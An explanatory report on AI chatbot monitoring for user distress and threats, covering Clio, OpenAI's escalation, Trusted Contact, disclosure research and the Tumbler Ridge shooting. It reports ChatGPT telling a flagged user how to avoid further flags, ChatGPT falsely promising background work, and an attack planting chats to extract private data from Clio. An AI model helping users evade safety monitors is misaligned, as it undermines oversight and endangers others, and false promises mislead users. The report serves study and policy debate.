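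In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. Finding the second fault required seeing the user's reaction, because nobody could have told from the code alone that the user wanted to keep that data.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful starting point for finding violations, but the number of people whose feelings are examined unnecessarily depends on how common violations are. If, for example, violations occurred in 4% of conversations with worsening mood and 2% of others, 96 of every 100 users whose mood the judges flagged would have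 had their feelings examined when there was no violation to find.

In one case, a search for ChatGPT's mistakes led to an inference about a user's emotions and then to a suspicion of fraud. The user had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message asking another person for a gift card. The judge flagged the chat because the increasingly intense pleas for money suggested that the user might be in distress. It then identified the combination of romance and money as a common pattern in scams. Sheahan called the detection fortunate and noted that using such a message to mislead someone would be misuse, for which OpenAI may act against the user's account.

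These inferences are likely to become more detailed. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's older reasoning models o3 and o1 did, and it had a better balance between missed problems and false alarms.

### What complaints would have missed

Complaints about emotional dependence can't establish how widespread the problem is. OpenAI and Anthropic estimated how common emotional use is by counting across all kinds of conversations, and OpenAI found that a small group of users accounts for much of it. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of crisis also depend on scanning chats.

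People can be harmed without being dissatisfied. Someone who talks to a chatbot instead of friends may enjoy it and have no reason to complain to the company. Someone who lets a chatbot make their decisions may be grateful for the help, even though it may weaken their autonomy. Anthropic studied conversations with that risk in January 2026, using similar methods. Sheahan reported that OpenAI's judges found some faults that users didn't appear to notice.

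Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning a sample of conversations was, then looked for groups of conversations where these ratings didn't match the results of the company's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their characters' combat statistics. Outsiders would find this kind of error very hard to discover, because users can't complain about a flag they don't know about.

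### How far aggregation protects users

Aggregation limits what analysts see, but software must process each conversation before combining the results. Clio does this in a restricted environment where a few authorised staff can open individual records.

In OpenAI's study, Phang and colleagues attached the classifiers' labels and survey answers to internal user identifiers so they could follow people over time. They did not store the text of the chats for the study or connect the labels to other information about the user, and the published charts are aggregate. Even so, the underlying data is a record of individual people's apparent emotions. Such a dataset could show, for example, that one account holder seemed lonely in 40% of conversations one month and 60% the next.

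Clio's privacy protections also depend on why Anthropic runs it. In a help page, Anthropic promises to focus on broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior". Tamkin and colleagues described different rules for safety investigations, in which Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can link results back to accounts. Only a few authorised staff have access, and the company does not punish users automatically based on Clio's groups. Someone in distress could still attract attention this way. The five-point scale that Claude used to rate concerning conversations gives potential self-harm as an example of level 4, "Likely needs review".

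The ordinary research mode may also be vulnerable. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting chats designed to be grouped with a target's. The minimum group size offers little protection if one attacker wrote all the other chats in the group. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the target's disease in up to 65% of cases, and their answers were almost always correct.

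The targeted medical chats were artificial, and the attack worked on fewer of them when the dataset was large. An attacker would also need to get the planted chats into the sample and see the results, some of which Anthropic now publishes. Before sharing results with the outside researchers, Anthropic staff reviewed every group by hand, and auditors from Imperial College London tried to identify users but failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations. Their attack undermines the assumption that several imperfect filters in a row guarantee privacy, but it doesn't show that anyone's chats have leaked.

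Companies and researchers that share chat logs often rely on the weaker protection of removing names and other identifying statements. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this protection in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. About 50,000 messages, or 4% of the total, concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood.

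The researchers removed messages in which people stated their demographic characteristics, then had an openly available language model guess the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The table compares the model's F1 scores with those from guessing the most common answer for every user.

| Attribute | F1, most common answer | F1, language model | Group the model identified worst |
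|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 | Pakistani users (53% correct) |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 | Women (50% correct) |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 | Users aged 45 or over (none of 59 correct) |

The model typically needed only the first 5% of a person's history to guess their country or gender correctly and stay correct as it read more. The country score may overstate the danger, however, because the text may still have contained place names. The paper's introduction describes removing them too, but its methods section mentions that step only for a separate count of disclosures. Users who write in Portuguese are also easy to place in Brazil.

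Zaman and Garimella used whole chat histories, not group descriptions like Clio's, so their result matters most for datasets that keep one person's chats together. They did not try to identify anyone by name or infer emotions. The model's reasoning relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, so a researcher who used its guesses to compare men's and women's emotional reliance on chatbots would put nearly half of the women in the wrong group.

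## How people behave when they think an intimate conversation is watched

OpenAI and Anthropic could count only what users chose to type. If people hold back because they think someone is watching, those counts are too low, and a crisis detector will miss people who don't disclose their distress. Some critics conclude that monitoring defeats its purpose because it discourages the disclosures it is meant to detect. Most of the evidence comes from related settings such as laboratory interviews, companion apps and suicide care. It suggests that people hold back most when they expect a person to judge them or act on what they reveal.

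### The virtual interviewer

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested whether people become guarded when they believe a person is watching. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken interview with Ellie, an animated character on a screen. Ellie asked about topics such as sleep. The character also asked about things the person felt guilty about, according to the university's news release, *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014).

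The researchers told some participants that Ellie was automated. They told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing Ellie's replies. Separately, they varied whether software or a person really controlled Ellie, which meant that many participants were wrong about how she was controlled.

Participants then filled in questionnaires. Fear of negative evaluation, such as worry that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings, averaged 16.5 points among those who believed Ellie was automated and 18.6 among the others. Impression management, the tendency to present oneself in a flattering light, averaged 56.3 in the first group and 59.8 in the second. Who really controlled Ellie made no significant difference to either score. If the same holds for chatbots, secret monitoring wouldn't inhibit users until they found out about it, and a prominent notice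 could inhibit them even if no one read their chats.

Abrams reported that video analysis showed more intense signs of sadness in people who thought Ellie was automated. One participant who believed people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

The effect was modest. The conference paper reports a standardised difference of 0.75 for fear of evaluation, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. The researchers also dropped 85 of the 239 participants, including those who did not believe what they had heard about Ellie, which weakens the random assignment. The questionnaires measured how inhibited people felt, not how much they revealed. The sadness result is useful only as a comparison between the groups.

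The supposed observer also took part in the conversation as it happened, whereas software scans a chatbot user's messages and staff may read them later. Survey research that Gratch and colleagues cite suggests that the delay matters. People in face-to-face interviews answered more honestly when they wrote their answers down and sealed them in an envelope, even though they knew someone would eventually read them.

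### Later experiments

Research with language models has complicated the idea that people open up more to machines. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 334 German students exchange answers to personal questions with a partner labelled as either human or AI. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by people and some by a language model. Words about the self, emotions and social life made up almost the same share of participants' writing under both labels, but participants who thought they were writing to an AI wrote less, averaging 182 words instead of 198.

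The topics may explain the difference from the Ellie study. The students answered questions about treasured memories and friendship, which carry little stigma. A meta-analysis cited by Gratch and colleagues found that computers increase disclosure most when people are asked about something illegal, unethical or stigmatised. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people with mental health problems, who might have the most to hide.

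*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) describes three experiments in which a total of 114 people answered questions from a person, a small robot and a smart speaker. The themes of their answers did not differ significantly between the person, the robot and the speaker, according to *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025). But the questions were scripted, which left little room for the themes to differ.

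Experiments that assign people a listener can also miss the effect of choosing one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports the finding in its title, from studies that gave some participants the listener they preferred and others the one they had rejected. Someone who picks a chatbot because it seems confidential may react more strongly to learning that it isn't.

These experiments varied who was listening, not whether a company was monitoring. *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) describes a more direct test from Saha's own research on social media. Once participants knew their use was being monitored, some posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language. But social media posts already have an audience, so the result may not apply to private chats.

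### What companion users regard as intrusion

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adult users, 10 of whom mainly used Replika. Several were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people they knew, because it would not judge them or gossip.

They were more wary of the company behind it. Some withheld full names, photos or identity numbers, and some used a false name or a separate email address. One reasoned that text could not really be traced to its author, while a photo of a face could. That may be optimistic, since Zaman and Garimella's model could often guess a user's country and gender from text alone.

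These precautions hide who is speaking more than what they say. A distressed user may write just as candidly under a false name, so a classifier could still flag the message and show a helpline. But the developer might not know where to send help.

Other interviewees trusted the company or thought their data too unimportant to matter. Several were more afraid of the company losing their chat history than of it keeping too much data, because the chatbot's memory sustained the relationship. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), however, people did not consistently disclose more to a chatbot presented as a companion that remembers than to one presented as a stranger that forgets.

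For *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) collected 2,909 Reddit posts from 79 communities over one year. Some users objected to proving their age with a selfie or identity document before talking to an imaginary character. As their chats became more intimate, users objected to staff reading them, to training on them and to stored memories. One compared stored memories to having surveillance at home while talking to friends.

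Some acted on these objections. One person deleted an account after the chatbot saved details about social anxiety and a traumatic experience. Another cancelled a paid subscription over a policy on training, and a self-described addict threatened to leave if the service required identification. Others recommended switching models or asked for one that would run on their own computers.

Posters often did not distinguish between training, moderation and personalisation, and experienced all three as being watched. A developer may therefore get little credit for monitoring only for safety.

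The purpose of monitoring mattered to the women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), who had sought sexual and reproductive health information. Nine worried about government access, for instance that someone could combine a question about abortion with an internet address in Texas. But 13 were comfortable with the inferences chatbots drew about them. One participant feared that a miscarriage would be mistaken for an abortion.

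Neither companion study can show how common these reactions are. Chiu and Foote interviewed active users, so they missed people who had quit over privacy, and they relied on what users remembered doing. Azam and colleagues searched for terms such as "privacy" and "delete account", so their sample was bound to be full of complaints. They could not check whether people who threatened to leave did so. Neither team compared users' chats before and after they learned about monitoring, so the studies don't establish that anyone became less candid.

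### Concealing suicidal thoughts from clinicians

Suicide care offers stronger evidence about how fear of consequences affects what people disclose, because a clinician may be able to hospitalise a patient against their will. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. *When the clinician becomes the manager* summarises the study as finding that 70% feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation, and that nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were reduced. Every participant had concealed such thoughts, so the 70% figure does not measure how many suicidal clients conceal them. Shame is another documented motive, and less coercion would not necessarily remove it.

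Young people also often keep suicidal thoughts from their clinicians. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Life in Mind's summary of the study reports that 39% had never told their clinician about the thoughts. The study lists doubt about confidentiality as a reason for 133 respondents.

Some people disclose only part of the truth. One participant in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told her therapist about the thoughts but not about her plan or how strongly she intended to act. Another played down thoughts of self-harm because she expected her providers to turn to hospital before trying therapy or medication. A classifier that grades severity from statements like the first participant's would underestimate the danger.

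These studies cover police much less than hospitals. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, which considers how to design automated crisis tools, feared that professionals would report them to "authorities" or have them hospitalised. One student held back from a counsellor partly because they were living outside their home state and did not know the reporting laws. Uncertainty about the rules can therefore deter people even if forced intervention is rare.

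Clinicians try to reduce that uncertainty. In *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians with military-affiliated clients said they explained early on what would and would not lead them to recommend hospitalization. A developer could likewise publish its thresholds for escalation, although the interviews did not measure whether these explanations made clients more open.

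People may confide in software partly because it seems unable to act on what they say. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* cites a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts can fade within a day, so some of the denials may have been true. But if other people denied their thoughts because they feared how the interviewer would respond, users might also hide such thoughts from a chatbot that can alert someone.

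### Whether monitoring defeats its own purpose

Monitoring can deter only people who know or suspect that it happens, and many users apparently give it little thought. A Prindle Institute essay (2026) observes that people who recoil from licence-plate cameras tell chatbots things they would hide from their closest friends. Such candour shows that monitoring has not silenced everyone, but users might be less candid if they knew when staff read chats or call the police.

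Some people in danger want help from another person. In the Australian survey, 153 respondents had told a professional because they worried that the thoughts would not go away and wanted help managing them. But they were talking to someone whose job was to help, and may not have wanted a technology company to choose who else found out. Features such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact give users more say in that choice by letting them name someone in advance.

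Even if monitoring silences some people, it may still help others enough to be worthwhile. Suppose a group of users in danger would all confide in an unmonitored chatbot. With monitoring, a fraction c of them stay silent, and the system flags 70% of the rest. Let b be the average benefit to a person who is flagged and L the average loss to a person who stays silent. Leaving aside the harm from false positives, monitoring does more good than harm if:

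0.7 × (1 − c) × b > c × L

If b and L are equal, monitoring is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 41% stay silent. If b is half of L, the limit falls to about 26%. If intervention harms people on average, b is negative and monitoring is not worthwhile even if nobody is deterred.

The experiments do not give a value for c. The Ellie study found a difference in average fear, which can't be converted into a percentage of people who would say nothing. The clinical evidence suggests that c depends on what happens after a flag. A banner with a helpline number doesn't threaten anyone's freedom, so it probably deters few people. Patients describe hiding from police visits and involuntary treatment, so the argument that monitoring defeats itself is much stronger against those interventions.

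### A trial that could settle the question

A developer could measure the deterrent effect with a randomised trial on a working chatbot. Adults who consented to a study of safety messages would all use the same service under the same escalation rules. One group would see only the ordinary privacy policy. A second group would also see a prominent notice that software scans chats and may suggest a helpline. A third group's notice would add that staff may read flagged chats and, in specified circumstances, contact other people. Every statement would have to be true, so the groups would differ only in what they noticed about the monitoring.

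The developer's own flags would be a poor measure of the result, because a drop in flags could mean that users felt better, had become guarded, were using coded language or had moved to another chatbot. Independent researchers would need to ask participants regularly whether they had had suicidal thoughts, whether they had told the chatbot and whether they had sought help elsewhere. The researchers would also have to explain when they would break confidentiality, which might lead some participants to hide suicidal thoughts from the researchers too.

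The trial would have to be large. If 1% of users would normally disclose suicidal thoughts during the study and a notice reduced that to 0.8%, each group would need about 35,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is far more people than took part in OpenAI and MIT's trial. The trial could be smaller if it recruited people who had recently had suicidal thoughts. If half of them would normally tell the chatbot and a notice reduced that to 40%, about 400 people per group would be enough.

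Such a trial would estimate c but not b, because the same escalation rules would apply to everyone. To find out whether escalation helps, a developer could introduce it region by region, in random order, and compare suicide attempts and emergency admissions among all users, including those who had stopped confiding in the chatbot.

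## How ChatGPT flags users at risk, and who is told

OpenAI already passes some of what it detects in ChatGPT to parents, friends or the police, depending on the user's age and who seems to be in danger. Most of this system is recent. When some users first began losing touch with reality in conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company did not yet search chats for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

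### From automated flag to human review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Automated systems look for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. When a system flags a conversation or account, a trained reviewer examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. After a ban, OpenAI also tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

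Few cases reach the closer investigation, where staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Its 2026 description also mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. But its US privacy policy allows disclosures to authorities to protect safety in general, so OpenAI could probably start referring self-harm cases without changing the policy.

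### Parents and trusted contacts

Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's chats, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notice contains only what OpenAI thinks the parents need to know to help keep the teenager safe.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional feature for adults called Trusted Contact. Suppose the nurse who typed "I can't do this any more" had already named her sister in ChatGPT's settings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the sister would have had a week to accept the invitation. If the automated system later detected talk of self-harm that suggested a serious safety concern, ChatGPT would tell the nurse that it might notify her sister. It would also encourage the nurse to contact her sister herself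 and suggest ways to start the conversation.

A small team then reviews the situation and usually aims to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the sister receives a short message saying self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asking her to check in. The message links to advice on difficult conversations and doesn't quote the chat.

ChatGPT warns the nurse before the human review, so she would learn that the system had flagged her even if the reviewers later dismissed the flag. She could remove her sister as a contact at any time. OpenAI did not explain what happens if a user does this between the warning and the notice.

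Leaving out the chat protects the nurse's privacy, but without it her sister cannot tell an emergency from a mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

| Situation | Who may be told | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Adult at risk of self-harm, no Trusted Contact | Nobody outside OpenAI, under the process it describes | Nothing; ChatGPT directs the user to helplines |
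| Adult at risk of self-harm, with a Trusted Contact | The contact | That self-harm came up in a concerning way |
| Teenager in acute distress, with a linked parent | The parent | What OpenAI thinks they need to support the teenager |
| User who may harm other people | The police | Not specified in OpenAI's description |

### Safety summaries

Warning signs can be spread over several conversations. A user might say on Monday that they want to die, then open a new chat on Wednesday to ask about the dose of a medicine. The question looks ordinary unless ChatGPT has some record of the first conversation. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT might also fail within one long conversation, suggesting a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but giving an unsafe answer many messages later.

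OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger related to suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from ChatGPT's ordinary memory and keeps them for a limited time, but does not say how long.

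OpenAI tested the notes together with new training that taught ChatGPT to use context more carefully. The table shows the improvement in safe responses in OpenAI's internal tests.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI did not give. If they are relative gains, a 50% improvement could mean safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also did not separate the effect of the notes from that of the training. The test conversations imitated difficult high-risk situations, so the results do not show how many real users received better help.

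In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI called them "generally accurate", but very different patterns of error could produce an average of 4.34. About two-thirds of the notes could have scored 4 and the rest 5, which might mean small slips, or about one in six could have scored 1 and the rest 5.

An error in a note could affect later, unrelated conversations. Suppose a novelist asks for help with a scene in which a character plans suicide, and the note attributes the plan to the novelist. When she later asks about her own prescription, ChatGPT might withhold part of the answer and suggest a helpline. Recording a real plan as fiction is more dangerous, because ChatGPT could then treat later warning signs as part of the story.

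The novelist would see only an oddly cautious reply, not the safety summary that caused it. OpenAI did not announce a way for users to read or correct these summaries, or say whether human reviewers see them. If reviewers do, one false statement in a summary could influence both ChatGPT's reply and the decision to alert someone, and the reviewer might take the summary as independent confirmation of the flag.

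In May 2026, Canadian privacy regulators concluded that OpenAI had not given everyone an easy and effective way to see, correct and delete their personal information, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). OpenAI agreed to explain users' options better and to notify them within three months that it may review their chats. The investigation began in 2023 and focused on how OpenAI trained its models, so it did not assess safety summaries.

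### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The percentages in the table come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, and the numbers of people are calculated from an assumed 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the user's chats | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
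|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows can't be added together, because one person may show more than one sign. The number of people affected over a year would be higher than the weekly figure if different people are in crisis in different weeks. The figures are not counts of diagnoses, and they leave out people who tell ChatGPT nothing about their state.

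### Why most flags could be wrong

Suicidal intent affects over a million users a week, but they are such a small share of all users that even a good detector could be wrong most of the time it raises a flag. The example below assumes that OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is the true rate and uses invented numbers for the detector's performance.

Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who are at risk, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of the others alone. The share of flags that are right is:

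(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.9 × 0.0015) ÷ [(0.9 × 0.0015) + (0.01 × 0.9985)] ≈ 0.12

The table gives the results for a million users, along with those for a detector that has a specificity of 99.9%.

| Result per million users | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| At risk but missed | 150 | 150 |
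| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 12% | about 57% |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten false positives. At 99%, a developer that alerted a relative after every flag would needlessly alarm about 88 of every 100 families it contacted.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch mistaken flags, but the number of flags makes that difficult. With 800 million users, the less specific detector would raise about 9 million flags a week. If each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. The more specific detector would still require about 3,900.

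A developer can instead have a second, more capable model check the flags, as OpenAI does for self-harm. If that model kept 90% of the correct flags and removed 95% of the false ones, the share of correct flags would rise from 12% to about 71%. The system would also miss nearly twice as many people at risk, 285 per million instead of 150. The improvement would be smaller if both models misjudged the same ambiguous messages.

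The example also casts some doubt on estimates of prevalence. A developer that counted the flags from the less specific detector would conclude that 1.1% of users were at risk, more than seven times the true rate. An estimate as low as 0.15% is credible only if the detector is extremely specific or the developer has corrected for false positives.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

The best-known dispute over OpenAI's escalation process concerns a user who threatened other people. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the user's account after the user described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

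People still disagree about how OpenAI reached that decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints by people who were present at the later shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part.

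The user opened a second account. In September 2026, Mark Follman of Mother Jones reported on the contents of both accounts after reviewing large parts of the chat history. ChatGPT sometimes refused the user's requests, but it also explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged the first account and suggested how to avoid another flag, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions about this reporting. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

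One of those questions was whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account. If they hadn't, either the detector failed or the user evaded it. If they had, the failure happened afterwards, when staff should have reviewed the flag and acted on it.

On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educator at the town's secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP two days later. It says it discovered the second account only after her name became public, and that it then gave the account to the police.

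Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa later that month. He said afterwards that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI did not quickly make its own, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy replied two days after the meeting in *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of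 the automated systems' thresholds.

According to the letter, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", so before the shooting. O'Leary did not say whether the company also reviewed earlier bans. If the change applied only to new flags, the June decision would have stood.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". When presenting the findings on ChatGPT's training in May, the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the shooting raised a separate question about what duty organisations should have to disclose risks to authorities. He thought Parliament might take up the question.

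British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September 2026. They allege that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. They want to recover public spending, including money for policing, mental health care and a replacement school.

The province relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist can have a duty to protect someone whom a patient threatens. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers usually have only the user's chats and account activity. *Tarasoff*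 also involved an identifiable victim, and those records may not mention one.

### The case for reporting more

Other users can see a threat on social media and report it, but normally only OpenAI can see a private conversation with ChatGPT. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining chatbot companies' safety systems are those who profit from them. He criticised the lack of an independent authority over the companies and supports requiring them to report violent threats.

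A report could also let the police combine the company's information with their own. The police in Tumbler Ridge had visited the shooter's home after a fire in 2023, and had at one point confiscated guns there and later returned them. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this, and the police didn't know about the chats.

Specialists in behavioural threat assessment bring such information together, usually in teams with expertise in both mental health and policing. One specialist told Mother Jones that organisations often document a concern, then talk themselves out of reporting it because they fear making a wrongful report.

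But it is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew of several warning signs, and they had confiscated guns, but the shooter used different ones. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police have often responded badly to reports. He still thinks companies should be liable when their products encourage harm.

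A far larger share of flags would be false for mass violence than for suicide, because so few people plan attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million ChatGPT users was planning one. Among 800 million users, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag about 720 of the 800 planners, along with roughly 800,000 other people. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Sending the police every flag would be useless to them, so any reporting duty would depend heavily on how well reviewers narrowed the list.

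The system would also miss some users. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor business accounts for safety, but it sells them partly on the promise that customers control their own data. One industry source told Mother Jones that OpenAI probably does not see violent ideas expressed on such accounts. A threat assessment leader described about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots and said most concerned possible violence at work.

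### Geist's case for transparency

Michael Geist, who specialises in internet law at the University of Ottawa, argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* against making companies report more of what users write. He thinks a low threshold for reporting would encourage companies to watch users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigations. He also doubts that such a rule would stay limited to chatbots, because technology companies carry almost everything people write. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their emails, and that he sees no significant difference between that and doing the same with chatbot conversations.

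Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and annual totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If the published standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better, but he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

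OpenAI already scans ChatGPT conversations and has people read some of them, which weakens Geist's comparison with email. A reporting rule would change what the company must do with the results rather than introduce the monitoring. But Geist is right that it would also give companies a reason to monitor more, since they could be penalized for missing a threat and might not be for a mistaken report.

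Transparency would have let outsiders question the threshold before the shooting rather than after, and Solomon would not have needed a meeting with executives to learn how the process worked. But transparency alone would not have alerted the police in June 2025.

Canada's proposed law is closer to Geist's position than to a general duty to report. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the bill covers chatbots as well as social media and would separately require chatbots to intervene in a crisis. Operators would have to publish a digital safety plan, but Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* explains that this duty concerns policies and internal statistics and doesn't require operators to report incidents.

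The bill may not require ChatGPT to be even this open about police reports. The text published by the Parliament of Canada applies the duty of transparency to every regulated service. But another law firm, BLG (2026), lists procedures for notifying the police among the things social media services must describe in their plans, so chatbots may not have to include them. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, says a new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, which could fill the gap.

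### A hidden setting and a slow queue

Trusted Contact can help only people who have set it up. When Rhitu Chatterjee tested the feature for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), neither she nor the other users she asked had received a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When the colleague asked about it aloud, ChatGPT first suggested that she might be thinking of another app, then confirmed that the feature existed after Chatterjee corrected it.

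OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations. This is a significant gap because Phang and colleagues found signs of emotional use far more often in voice than in text. In text, ChatGPT may suggest the feature to a user who seems to be struggling. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was less sure that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Such people often believe they are a burden to others.

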